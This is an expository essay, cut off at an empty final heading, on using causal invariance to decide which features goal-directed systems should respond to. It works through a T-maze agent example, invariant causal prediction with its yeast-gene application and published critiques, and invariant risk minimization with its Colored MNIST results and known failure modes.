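# Causal invariance as a test of which situation features matter to goal-directed behavior

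## The question and the causal concepts it needs

A causal relation is invariant if it stays the same when the circumstances around it change. For example, temperature falls with altitude in much the same way in Austria and Switzerland, although the two countries have different mountains. Statisticians use causal invariance to find causes in data, and machine-learning researchers use it to build predictors that still work outside their training conditions.

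Causal invariance suggests a way to decide which features of a situation should matter to a system that pursues a goal. A trained system may act toward its goal in one setting and not in another, and someone then has to judge whether the difference between the settings should have mattered. On the causal proposal, a feature is *substantive*, meaning that the behavior ought to respond to it, if it belongs to the mechanism that produces the outcome. A feature is *spurious* if it only accompanies the outcome. The proposal is attractive because it seems to replace a judgment with a fact about how the world works, but it may still depend on judgment. Someone must first choose the variables that describe the situation, decide which changes to consider and specify the goal, and any of those choices could already determine the answer.

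### One maze, two explanations

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind built a small test case in which an agent moves through a simulated T-shaped maze. A reward pill lies at the end of the left or right arm, and the episode stops when the agent reaches either end. The floor is grass or sand. The researchers trained one agent only on mazes where sand came with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right. They trained another on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

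Suppose that an agent reaches the pill every time in mazes with the usual pairing. It may be going wherever the pill is. It may just as well be turning left on sand and right on grass, with no regard for the pill at all. The two rules produce the same choice in every such maze, so no amount of watching will separate them. One has to break the pairing, for instance by moving the pill and leaving the floor alone. (What the two agents did under that treatment belongs with the other experiments on trained agents, later on.)

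An experiment of this kind answers the descriptive question of what the agent tracks, but leaves open the normative question of which changes to the maze a pill-seeking behavior *ought* to track. Following the floor is a fault only because the designers wanted an agent that collects pills and would keep collecting them elsewhere. Déletang and colleagues write of the "intended criteria" for the agent's decisions, and the intention is the designers'. If they had wanted a machine that sorts floors, with sand to the left and grass to the right, the floor-follower would be working correctly and the pill would be a distraction.

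Nearly everyone would agree that in this maze one should track the pill and ignore the floor. The causal proposal is interesting because it offers a reason for this answer that might also apply to cases where people have no ready intuition.

### The maze as a causal model

A *variable* is a quantity that can take different values. The researchers' model of the maze has four: the pill's location (R), the floor type (F), the end of the maze that the agent chooses (T), and whatever in the making of the mazes matches the pill's location to the floor type (C). It is useful to add a fifth, the *utility* (U), which measures how well the agent achieves the goal. Here U is 1 if the agent gets the pill and 0 if it does not. Utility is the target variable in problems of action, as the predicted outcome Y is in problems of prediction.

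A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. In the maze, arrows run from C to R and F, from R and F to T, and from R and T to U. R and F both have arrows to T because the agent can see both the pill and the floor, and either might influence it. There is no arrow from F to U, so the floor can affect the utility only through what the agent does.

C is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither affects the other. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, take the idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that if two quantities are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or a third causes both. In their example, the frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe fairly well, perhaps because economic development affects both,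 but data on storks and births alone cannot show which causal explanation is right.

A *structural causal model* puts equations in place of the arrows, one for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. For the maze:

- C = the toss of a fair coin
- R = left if C is heads, right if C is tails
- F = sand if C is heads, grass if C is tails
- T = π(R, F, ε), where ε is random noise in the agent's choice
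- U = 1 if T = R, otherwise 0

The function π is the *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses "decision rule" for the rule governing one decision and "policy" for an agent's whole collection of decision rules. The two are the same when the agent makes a single choice between left and right. The pill-follower's policy is T = R. The floor-follower's policy is T = left on sand and T = right on grass.

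Each equation expresses a *mechanism*, the rule by which a variable depends on its direct causes. In the language of probability, the joint distribution splits into one factor for each mechanism:

P(C, R, F, T, U) = P(C) · P(R | C) · P(F | C) · P(T | R, F) · P(U | R, T)

A joint distribution can be factored in different ways that fit the same data equally well. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, notes that Bayes' rule lets us reverse the arrow between two variables without changing their joint distribution. The equations of a structural causal model, however, do have a direction. For example, the force of a push affects where a book ends up on a desk, but moving the book does not affect a force that has yet to be applied.

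An *intervention* is an outside change to one variable's value or mechanism that leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A *hard* intervention fixes the value. For instance, do(R = left) replaces the line for R with "R = left". A *soft* intervention alters the function or the noise without fixing the value. For example, the program that makes the mazes might put the pill on the usual side for that floor in only 80% of mazes.

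Observing a variable's value and setting it can lead to different predictions. In ordinary mazes, P(R = left | F = sand) = 1. If an experimenter lays the sand by hand, the coin toss still determines where the pill goes, so P(R = left | do(F = sand)) = 1/2. The floor-follower, which found the pill in every ordinary maze, now finds it in only half, while the pill-follower still finds it in all of them.

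An *environment* is a setting from which data come. Mazes with the usual pairing form one environment, mazes with the 80% pairing another, and mazes in which a separate coin flip determines where the pill goes a third. All three have the same variables, but the distributions differ. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) allow that environments can come from a designed experiment or from changes that nobody controlled or can describe exactly.

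Unlike the other variables in the model of the maze, the outcome variable U is there because the designers cared about pills. Cho observes that people choose the outcome variable according to their interests, and that anyone who builds a causal model must argue for which variables to include and which to leave out.

### Autonomy and independent mechanisms

Writing do(R = left) and leaving the other four lines unchanged assumes that those four still hold after the intervention. The economist Trygve Haavelmo examined this assumption in 1944 under the name *autonomy*, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. He used the example of a car tested on a flat, dry road. The tests can establish a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, good enough for driving at any chosen speed. But the relation doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail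 as soon as any working part changes. It has little autonomy because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are highly autonomous by comparison, since they describe how some parts of the car work whatever happens in the others.

Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A relation is more autonomous the larger the part it holds in of the class of all structures the system might conceivably have. Autonomy is therefore relative to that class, which a theorist has to specify. It also differs from persistence in the data, because a fragile relation can last for years if nothing disturbs it. Haavelmo called a relation *confluent* if it is derived by combining others, and such a relation is never more autonomous than the ones it combines. "Sand means left" is confluent because it depends on both the line for R and the line for F. It breaks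 if either changes, although it held without exception in every ordinary maze. "Reaching the pill's end pays 1" depends only on the line for U.

Schölkopf and colleagues state the modern version as the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, that the process generating a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that "do not inform or influence each other." The part about influence is Haavelmo's point that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. The principle adds that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. Their example is the joint distribution of altitude and temperature at weather stations. If it is factored as P(altitude) · P(temperature | altitude), only P(altitude) differs much between Austria and Switzerland, because the physics relating altitude to temperature is the same in both. If it is factored as P(temperature) · P(altitude | temperature),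 both factors may differ.

None of this is guaranteed to hold in a real system. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats autonomy as a modularity assumption, and for systems that evolve it also requires that the same causal law govern every moment. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give a medical case in which the assumption fails. Administering a treatment may change how a patient behaves or how the outcome is measured, and then the equation for the outcome differs from the one that held when patients took the treatment on their own. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is more sceptical. She roughly defines a modular system as one where each effect has a cause all its own, and Cartwright (2001) argues that some causal systems have this feature but that we can't presume it in others. In a carburetor, an example she has used elsewhere, the design ties several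 causal laws together, so nobody can change one of them alone.

The usual defense is that replacing an equation is an operation on a model and doesn't imply that anyone could make the same change to the physical system. This preserves the definition of an intervention, but it is less help to someone testing a real system, who needs changes they can carry out. The problem is less serious for the maze. C sets the pill and floor together, so the maze as generated offers no way to change the pill alone, but the experimenter can use the simulator to move the pill and leave everything else unchanged.

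Systems that learn add a further complication. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) notes that a model may be invariant to some changes and not to others. It gives the example of a human cognitive mechanism, which can plausibly stay the same within a day while the visual input varies, yet shift as a child develops or as someone learns. The same applies to a trained agent. Its policy is one of the mechanisms in the model, and training fits that policy to the other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an agent's decision rule does not obey the principle of independent mechanisms.

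### Three kinds of change and two readings of the criterion

Moving the pill from the left to the right changes the value of a cause but not the line for U. A pill-seeking agent should then walk the other way, and the policy T = R already produces that behavior.

If the pill stays where it is but becomes poisonous, a mechanism changes, and now U = 1 if T differs from R. Walking to the pill is then the wrong choice wherever it lies, so the agent needs a different policy.

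Or replace the sand with grass and touch nothing else. The floor is a mere correlate. It does not appear in the line for U, so an agent that can see the pill has no reason to change either its steps or its policy. (An agent that could not see the pill would have a use for the floor, which is one reason why "spurious" needs a discussion of its own.)

With these cases side by side, the phrase "belongs to the mechanism that produces the outcome" turns out to be ambiguous.

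On reading (a), the stability reading, a feature is substantive if its relation to the outcome is stable across environments. The pill's location passes because, given where the pill is and which end the agent chose, the utility is the same in all three environments described above. The floor fails because going left on sand succeeds every time under the usual pairing, in 80% of mazes under the loosened one, and half the time when a separate coin places the pill. Peters and colleagues build on this kind of stability. Conditional on all its direct causes, a target's distribution stays the same under interventions on any variable except the target itself. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the informal counterpart, calling a correlation spurious if there is no reason to expect it to last in the form that past data showed.

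On reading (b), the mechanism-change reading, a feature is substantive if changing it alters the mechanism, so that a different policy may become the right one. Kenton and colleagues similarly characterize agents as systems that would switch to another policy if their actions had different effects.

The two readings disagree about both the pill's location and the poison. On the stability reading, the pill's location is a clear example of a substantive feature. On the mechanism-change reading, moving the pill is not a change that counts, because every line for the outcome stays the same and the old policy still works. Poisoning the pill is the most important change in the maze on the mechanism-change reading, but it is a serious problem for the stability reading. The pill's location has no stable relation to utility across an environment with wholesome pills and one with poisonous pills, so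 a search for stable relations would discard the pill along with the floor. Peters and colleagues exclude such cases from their basic setting by assuming that environments do not differ through interventions on the target.

Adding a variable to a model can sometimes turn a change of mechanism into a change of value. Suppose that poisonous pills are red and wholesome ones green. Once the model includes color, a single equation gives U from T, R and color in every environment, and the poison is represented by another value of a cause. Haavelmo considered the same approach for consumer demand, where a buyer's schedule may shift with every purchase and yet follow one fixed relation if the model includes the buyer's current position as a variable. Whether an event counts as a change of mechanism or a change of value therefore depends partly on which variables the modeler includes, which is a reason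 to doubt that the criterion can be free of human choices.

The prediction methods use the stability reading, which is reasonable for their purpose. A predictor takes the values of some features as inputs and needs one rule that works in every environment, which is possible only if the target's mechanism stays the same. A system that acts also has to respond to the pill's position, but it has to drop its rule if pills become poisonous, and the stability reading doesn't account for this.

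## Invariant causal prediction: the direct causes as the stable predictors

*Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) presents a method for finding causes by looking for relations that stay the same across environments.

*Invariant causal prediction* takes a target variable Y, a list of candidate predictors and data from several environments. It returns the predictors it can identify as direct causes of Y at a chosen confidence level.

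### The procedure and its guarantee

The method assumes that some set of predictors, S*, has the same relation to the target in every environment. In the linear version this means

Y = μ + γ*·X + ε,

where the coefficients γ* are nonzero only for the predictors in S*, and the noise ε is independent of those predictors. The intercept, the coefficients and the distribution of the noise must be the same in all environments. The predictors themselves may have any distribution.

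This assumption isn't stated in terms of causes, but in a linear structural causal model the direct causes of Y satisfy it as long as no environment includes an intervention on Y itself.

The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the subset satisfies the assumption, at a significance level α such as 5%.
2. Keep the subsets that pass, meaning those that the test doesn't reject.
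3. Return the intersection Ŝ, the predictors that appear in every subset that passed.

The third step is needed because several subsets usually pass, and the data can't show which of them is S*. A predictor that is in all of them is in S*, whichever subset that is.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for the first step. The slower one fits a regression to all environments but one and checks how well it predicts the one left out. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

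If the tests are valid, the output lies within S* with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is short. Suppose that S* passes its own test. Then S* is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection can't contain anything outside S*. And because S* satisfies the hypothesis by assumption, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Therefore

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(S* passes) ≥ 1 − α.

With ten candidate predictors, there are 1,024 subsets to test. No correction for multiple testing is needed, because the proof only requires the test of the true set of direct causes to be correct.

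The guarantee limits how often the method lists something that isn't a cause, but not how many causes it misses, so an empty list always satisfies it. Being on the list is therefore good evidence that a feature is substantive in the causal sense, but a missing feature may be either spurious or a cause that the data were too poor to confirm.

### A worked example

Let X1 be a cause of Y, and let X2 be an effect of Y:

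- Y = X1 + noise
- X2 = Y + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1. X1 has variance 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B. Environment C, used later, is the same as A except that the noise in X2 has variance 4. The table gives the coefficients from regressing Y on each set of predictors and the variance of the remaining error.

| Predictors | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | error 2 | error 5 | error 2 |
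| X1 | 1; error 1 | 1; error 1 | 1; error 1 |
| X2 | 2/3; error 2/3 | 5/6; error 5/6 | 1/3; error 4/3 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/2, 1/2; error 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2; error 1/2 | 4/5, 1/5; error 4/5 |

With only A and B, and enough data for the tests to detect any difference, the empty set fails because Y varies more in B than in A. {X2} fails because its coefficient changes from 2/3 to 5/6, while {X1} passes.

{X1, X2} also passes, although X2 is an effect of Y. Given X1, the remaining variation in X2 comes from the noise in Y and X2's own noise. Half of that variance comes from Y in both environments, so the best predictor of Y uses X2 the same way in both. Stability across these two environments therefore doesn't single out the causes, but the intersection of {X1} and {X1, X2} is {X1}, which is correct.

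Someone who wanted only the best stable predictor would have picked {X1, X2}, because it halves the error variance. In environment C, however, weighting X1 and X2 equally gives an error variance of 5/4, compared with 1 for using X1 alone. Once C is included, {X1, X2} fails its test because its coefficients in C are 4/5 and 1/5 rather than equal. The output is still {X1}, which is now the only set that passes.

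### Why the environments limit the output

With a single environment, the method always returns the empty set, apart from testing errors. The hypothesis for the empty set is that Y has the same distribution in every environment, which is trivially true when there is only one. The empty set is therefore accepted, and its intersection with any other accepted sets is empty.

The method can fail in the same way with two environments. Y has the same distribution in A and C, since the only change is to one of its effects. The empty set passes again, so the method doesn't find X1. It can find causes of Y only if the environments differ in something that affects Y.

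Setting aside errors in the tests, adding environments never shrinks the output as long as some subset still passes. Each new environment adds a condition that every subset must meet, so it can only remove subsets from those that pass, and the intersection of the remaining subsets is at least as large as before. If no subset passes, Peters and colleagues return the empty set by convention.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, the paper proves that environments with a separate intervention on each predictor are enough to find every direct cause, provided that each intervention changes its predictor's distribution. In some graphs a single intervention is enough, if it acts on a direct cause that all the other direct causes feed into.

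The T-maze illustrates these limits. The target is utility, and the candidate predictors are the pill's location, the floor and the end the agent chooses. The three environments introduced earlier differ in how closely the floor matches the pill's location. An agent that follows the pill succeeds every time, so utility never varies. The empty set of predictors therefore passes the invariance test, and the method identifies no direct causes.

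If the agent follows the floor instead, its success rate differs between the three environments, so the empty set fails. The pill's location and the chosen end together predict utility in the same way in every environment. So do the pill's location and the floor, because the floor determines which way this agent turns. The intersection contains only the pill's location. It leaves out the floor, but also the chosen end, which is a direct cause of utility. Recovering the chosen end would require another environment in which the agent chooses differently, for instance at random.

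### Interventions on the target, hidden causes and selection

Poisoning the pills in some of the mazes would break the requirement that no environment changes Y's own mechanism. With enough data, the method would then reject every subset and return the empty set. This produces no false causes, but it can waste a lot of good data. In the discussion printed with the paper, Niels Richard Hansen objected that a single bad environment is enough to destroy the result, even when some model is very close to invariant.

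The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable confounds Y with its observed causes. Suppose X1 affects X2, X2 affects Y, and a hidden variable H affects both X2 and Y. The environments differ in X1. Among cases with the same value of X2, those that differ in X1 also tend to differ in H, and therefore in Y, so {X2} fails even though X2 is the only observed direct cause. {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass, and the method returns X1, an indirect cause.

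Peters and colleagues show that such errors are usually limited. The output still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, provided that the independences in the data reflect the causal graph rather than effects that happen to cancel out. They also describe a version that allows hidden confounders, but its search requires far more computation.

Selective data can produce a worse error. Suppose that X and Y don't affect each other but both affect whether a case gets into the data. X and Y can then be correlated within the recorded cases, and if the environments differ in X, the method can report X as a cause of Y. Two groups of commentators raised this problem, and the authors accepted it. They replied that predictions from X remain valid as long as the same selection operates in every environment. But an agent couldn't change Y by changing X.

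### Simulations and yeast genes

In the paper's simulations, which covered 100 settings with 1,000 data sets each, the method listed a false cause at most about 5% of the time, as guaranteed. The error rates of all the other methods reached 40% or more. Invariant causal prediction was less successful at recovering the complete set of causes, doing best in 23 of the 100 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise did best in 54.

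The main application used data that Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014 on gene activity in yeast. The data cover 6,170 genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. The ordinary yeast served as one environment and the pooled deletion strains as the other.

The strain without gene A can show whether A affects gene B, so the researchers had to keep that strain out of the analysis and use it only to check the result. They split the deletions into three blocks and looked for the effects of the genes in each block using only the other two. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, since deleting that gene is an intervention on Y. For each target, they preselected ten candidate causes and tested only sets of up to three, which cut the number of tests from 1,024 to 176.

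A predicted effect counted as confirmed if deleting the supposed cause moved the target gene's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. The method found eight effects that could be checked, and six were confirmed. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. Each competing method got one or two of its eight top-ranked pairs right.

The result depended somewhat on the settings. When the researchers relaxed the requirement for model fit, the method made 21 predictions, and nine were correct, which is still far better than chance.

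Six out of eight is a good success rate, but the method found very few of the effects present. A guessing rate of 9.2% over roughly nine million pairs of deleted gene and target implies that more than 800,000 pairs meet the criterion. Many of those effects are presumably indirect, and the method is meant to find only direct causes. But the check can't distinguish direct from indirect effects, so the six confirmations are evidence of causal influence without showing that it is direct.

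### Objections in the published discussion

The paper appeared with a reply and comments from more than twenty groups of statisticians. The most important objection for the causal criterion came from Philip Dawid and Vanessa Didelez, who both questioned what S* is. Suppose that X5 affects Y only through X4, and that nothing in the available environments disturbs the link between X5 and X4. Then a set with X5 in place of X4 is equally stable. But if someone later sets X4 by hand, that set no longer predicts Y in the same way. Dawid argued that the data give no grounds for believing that an invariance found in the observed environments will persist in a new one. Justifying that belief requires further assumptions, and he asked what they should be.

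The authors conceded that their wording had been confusing and restated the theorem. The new version considers any larger collection of environments that includes the observed ones, and any set of predictors that is invariant across the whole collection. With probability at least 1 − α, the method's output lies within that set. This is an improvement because the guarantee now covers environments not yet observed. It still assumes that an invariant set exists for the larger collection, and someone has to decide which environments belong in that collection.

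Didelez suggested starting from the decision instead, by asking which manipulable variables are most effective for steering Y. An agent with a goal faces much the same question, and the answer need not be the full set of direct causes.

Other commentators doubted that the method would be useful outside biology. The paper's second application concerned which of 4,739 American school pupils earned a bachelor's degree, and its two environments were pupils living nearer to and farther from a four-year college. Of 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed, and the predictors common to all of those were test scores and whether the father had a college degree. Tyler VanderWeele called the finding about test scores hardly surprising. He challenged researchers to find an application in social science, where everything typically influences everything else, whose results are "neither trivial nor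 absurd." The authors supported the challenge and didn't claim to have met it.

Qingyuan Zhao and three colleagues at Stanford tried invariant causal prediction on a well-known data set about signalling among 11 proteins. It identified three causal relationships, only one of which matched a known interaction. They suspected that the linear model was too restrictive. The method's developers instead attributed the poor match to interventions on the target proteins, and reported much better agreement when they ran the method on pairs of environments and combined the results.

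### Extensions and current standing

The linear model was, in principle, the easiest restriction to remove. The nonlinear version tests whether the whole distribution of Y given the chosen predictors is the same in every environment. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) compared several such tests in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*. They found that performance depended heavily on the unknown causal structure, and that the causes became hard to detect when there were more than two.

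*Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) extends the method to ordered data, such as time series. It looks for conditional distributions that don't change over time, so the user no longer has to divide the data into known environments.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects, direct or indirect. The direct causes are then the smallest invariant set. Environments A and B in the worked example don't meet these conditions, because {X1, X2} is invariant across them even though it contains an effect of Y.

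Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of predictors has stable, nonzero coefficients, even with two environments and linear relations. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve every case. They also observed that the original method can easily return the empty set when there are too few interventions.

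Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) address both problems in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*. For each predictor, they search for the most stable set that leaves it out. If even that set is clearly unstable, the predictor must belong to every invariant set. An optimization solver can run this search without listing every subset, although the worst case remains hard. In their experiments, this approach detected more causes than the original method.

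Part of the gain arises because the faster of the two original tests can miss a change in the regression coefficient. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where Y = X1 + noise and X2 is a noisy copy of X1. Between environments, the variance of X1 rises from 1 to 4 while the variance of the copying noise falls from 4 to 1. The coefficient of Y on X2 changes from 1/5 to 4/5, but the errors of the pooled regression have the same distribution in both environments. {X2} therefore passes along with {X1}, and the intersection is empty. The slower test would detect the change because the errors of a regression fitted in the first environment have a larger variance in the second (twice as large if the noise in Y has variance 1).

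Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still treat the 2016 paper as the starting point of the field, and *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) calls it seminal. Some now use the method for more modest purposes than finding causes. For example, *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) turns the test into a soft score that favors stable features, partly because exact testing is hard with many variables and limited data.

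*Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) applies the subset test to correlations drawn from language models' answers, with different patient populations as the environments. A stable predictor found this way describes associations implied by a model's answers, which may not hold in actual patients.

All of these methods select from variables that someone has already defined. They don't work directly on raw inputs such as image pixels, where a system first has to learn the features.

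## Invariant risk minimization: stable predictors from learned features

A camera above the T-maze would record a grid of pixels, none of which is the pill's location, and changing a single pixel doesn't move the pill. Invariant causal prediction has nothing useful to select from, because no set of pixels contains the direct causes of reaching the pill. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the things a camera captures, not between pixels. Text poses the same problem, since no column of the data gives a review's sentiment or a question's topic.

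*Invariant risk minimization* learns features and checks their stability at the same time, but it still needs data from separate environments. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, compared with 90% in another. A network trained on the pooled photographs may rely on the grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Keeping the photographs from each country separate shows that the link between cows and grass varies. Shuffling all the examples together, as is commonly done, discards that information.

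### The objective

The method splits a predictor into a *representation* Φ, which turns the input into features, and a *classifier* w, which turns the features into a prediction. The *risk* Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, as measured by some loss function. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization*, makes the total risk as small as possible and takes no account of which environment an example came from. Invariant risk minimization adds a constraint:

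- minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w
- subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint requires solving a separate minimization in each environment. A single classifier can be optimal in both countries if Φ retains only the animal's shape, but not if Φ retains the background, because the best classifier for the second country then gives grass more weight than the best one for the first. For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that the average value of Y, given the features, is the same in every environment where those feature values occur. This is looser than the requirement in invariant causal prediction because the amount of noise in Y may vary between environments.

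When several sets of variables give stable predictions, invariant causal prediction keeps only the variables common to all of them, while invariant risk minimization uses the stable predictor with the lowest error. In environments A and B of the previous section's worked example, invariant risk minimization would use both the cause X1 and X2, an effect of the target. Across A and C, where invariant causal prediction selects no variables, invariant risk minimization uses X1, which gives the only stable linear predictor with any predictive power.

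Invariant risk minimization also returns a different kind of answer, a function of the input with no list of features or confidence level. Someone who wants to know whether a particular feature is substantive has to examine how the function's output depends on that feature.

### The gradient penalty

The two-level problem is hard to solve for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a version called IRMv1:

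minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy classifier, a number that multiplies every prediction. The first term is the ordinary training error. The gradient in the second term measures how the error in environment e would change if every prediction were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero, no rescaling would help in that environment. Squaring it prevents a positive gradient in one environment from canceling a negative one in another. The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance, and at λ = 0 the method reduces to ordinary training.

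In the worked example, suppose we predict Y as 3/4 of X2. The best coefficient is 2/3 in environment A and 5/6 in B, so the predictions are too large in A and too small in B. With squared error, the gradients are 3/8 in A and −3/4 in B, and the penalty is (45/64)λ, or about 0.7λ. Predicting Y as X1 gives a gradient of zero in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

The gradient penalty changes smoothly as a representation's weight on X2 reaches zero, which is the solution the method is supposed to find. The distance between w and the best classifier for each environment would be a more obvious penalty, but it jumps at that point, because the best classifier needs an ever larger weight to offset the representation's shrinking weight on X2.

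### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of the method uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They colored each image red or green to match its final label, but swapped the color in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

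| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Color alone | 85% | 10% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape | 75% | 75% |

No classifier based on shape can be expected to exceed 75% accuracy, because the shape of a digit gives no information about whether its label was flipped. Ordinary training exceeded 75% on the training data by using color, but did far worse than guessing on the test data, where the correlation between color and label was reversed. Invariant risk minimization was less accurate on the training data but came within about eight points of 75% on the test data.

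Color here is an effect of the label, like X2 in the worked example. Unlike shape, it carries information about the random flips. When shape and color point to different labels, color is right 57% of the time in the first training environment and 75% in the second, but less than 4% of the time in the test environment. Relying on color is therefore the best policy for anyone who expects more data like the training data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the word "spurious" for such features, since a label that causes a feature is really connected to it.

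The method discards color because the designers varied the reliability of color and kept that of shape constant. If they had done the opposite, there would have been the same reason to discard shape.

The test result also benefited from how the network was selected. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random training settings for their own method and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. Their selection of the network therefore used information about the reversal, which the method was supposed to handle without having seen it.

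### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear representations, a predictor that is stable across sufficiently varied training environments is also stable across all environments that share the same underlying relation. The number of environments their theorem requires grows with the number of inputs, which is a problem for images because they have many inputs. They reported that two environments were often enough in practice, and left the nonlinear case open.

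Rosenfeld and colleagues found a sharper limit in a simplified model. Each example has some invariant features, whose distribution given the label never changes, and d environmental features, whose average given the label differs between environments. All the features have Gaussian noise, and the system receives a linear mixture of them. If there are more than d training environments, then under mild conditions the method finds the best predictor that uses only the invariant features. If there are d or fewer, and the environments' averages are linearly independent, the solution relies on environmental features.

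A learned representation can combine unstable features into one that is stable across the training environments. Suppose two environmental features have equal noise. For examples with a positive label, they average 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, with the signs reversed for a negative label. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 in both environments, so it passes the invariance constraint. Including the sum also lowers the error, because it adds information to the invariant features, so minimizing the objective selects it. In a new environment where the averages are −3 and −1, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 2 and −1 would have ruled out the sum.

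Colored MNIST is an easy case by this standard, with two environments and a single spurious dimension. Photographs can differ in lighting, background, camera and many other ways, yet standard collections often have only about four environments. The result also weakens the case for reading "substantive" as "stable", because a system that builds its own features can search for combinations that happen to be stable across the environments it has. When the variables are fixed in advance, only those variables can pass the test by accident.

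With a nonlinear representation, even counting dimensions offers no protection. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. Their representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls but all features outside them, where the classifier uses them as ordinary training would. Since almost no training examples fall outside the balls, the gradient penalty is tiny and the predictor looks invariant. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every example falls outside, so the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time, apart from a small correction.

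This proves that the objective permits such a predictor, though not that a neural network would learn it. But the method was appealing because it was supposed to work in environments unlike the training ones, and here the objective can't distinguish predictors that work there from predictors that fail. Training on environments that cover the whole range of possibilities would remove the problem, but then ordinary training should work about as well.

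### What the gradient penalty misses

The original definition requires the average label to be the same in every environment for each value of the features. The gradient penalty only tests whether multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would lower the loss, so a predictor can pass this test while still depending on color.

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two binary signals, shape and color, with labels of +1 and −1. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment. Color disagrees with it in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and in 90% in the test environment. The fully invariant predictor outputs 0.8 or −0.8, depending on shape alone. Enforcing the gradient constraint exactly gives a predictor whose output still takes its sign from shape, but with a magnitude of 0.96 when color agrees with shape and 0.29 when it doesn't.

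In the first environment, the label averages 0.95 where the prediction is 0.96, and 0.38 where it is 0.29, so the first prediction is slightly too high and the second is too low. These errors offset each other, so no common rescaling would improve the predictions. Adding more environments of this kind doesn't help, because the gradient depends linearly on how often color is wrong. If it is zero at two error rates, it is zero at all of them.

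On the test environment, this predictor's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. All three still choose the label that shape indicates, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 and ordinary training did about equally well. IRMv1 failed less badly than the theory predicted, but it no longer had the advantage it showed on the original Colored MNIST.

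Even the full definition doesn't always single out one answer. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which each of two features predicts the label stably on its own, but the two together do not. The method keeps the feature with the lower training error, which can be the one that performs worse in the least favorable environment. Both features pass the stability test for being the substantive one, and the choice between them depends on which environments happened to be in the training data.

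With finite data, random variation makes every correlation differ slightly between samples, so exact invariance usually disappears. In one calculation, shifting the proportions by half a percentage point or less left only one invariant predictor, a useless one that always outputs zero. In practice, λ has to be large enough to discourage unstable features but small enough to tolerate chance differences. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

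### Benchmarks, and when the method should help

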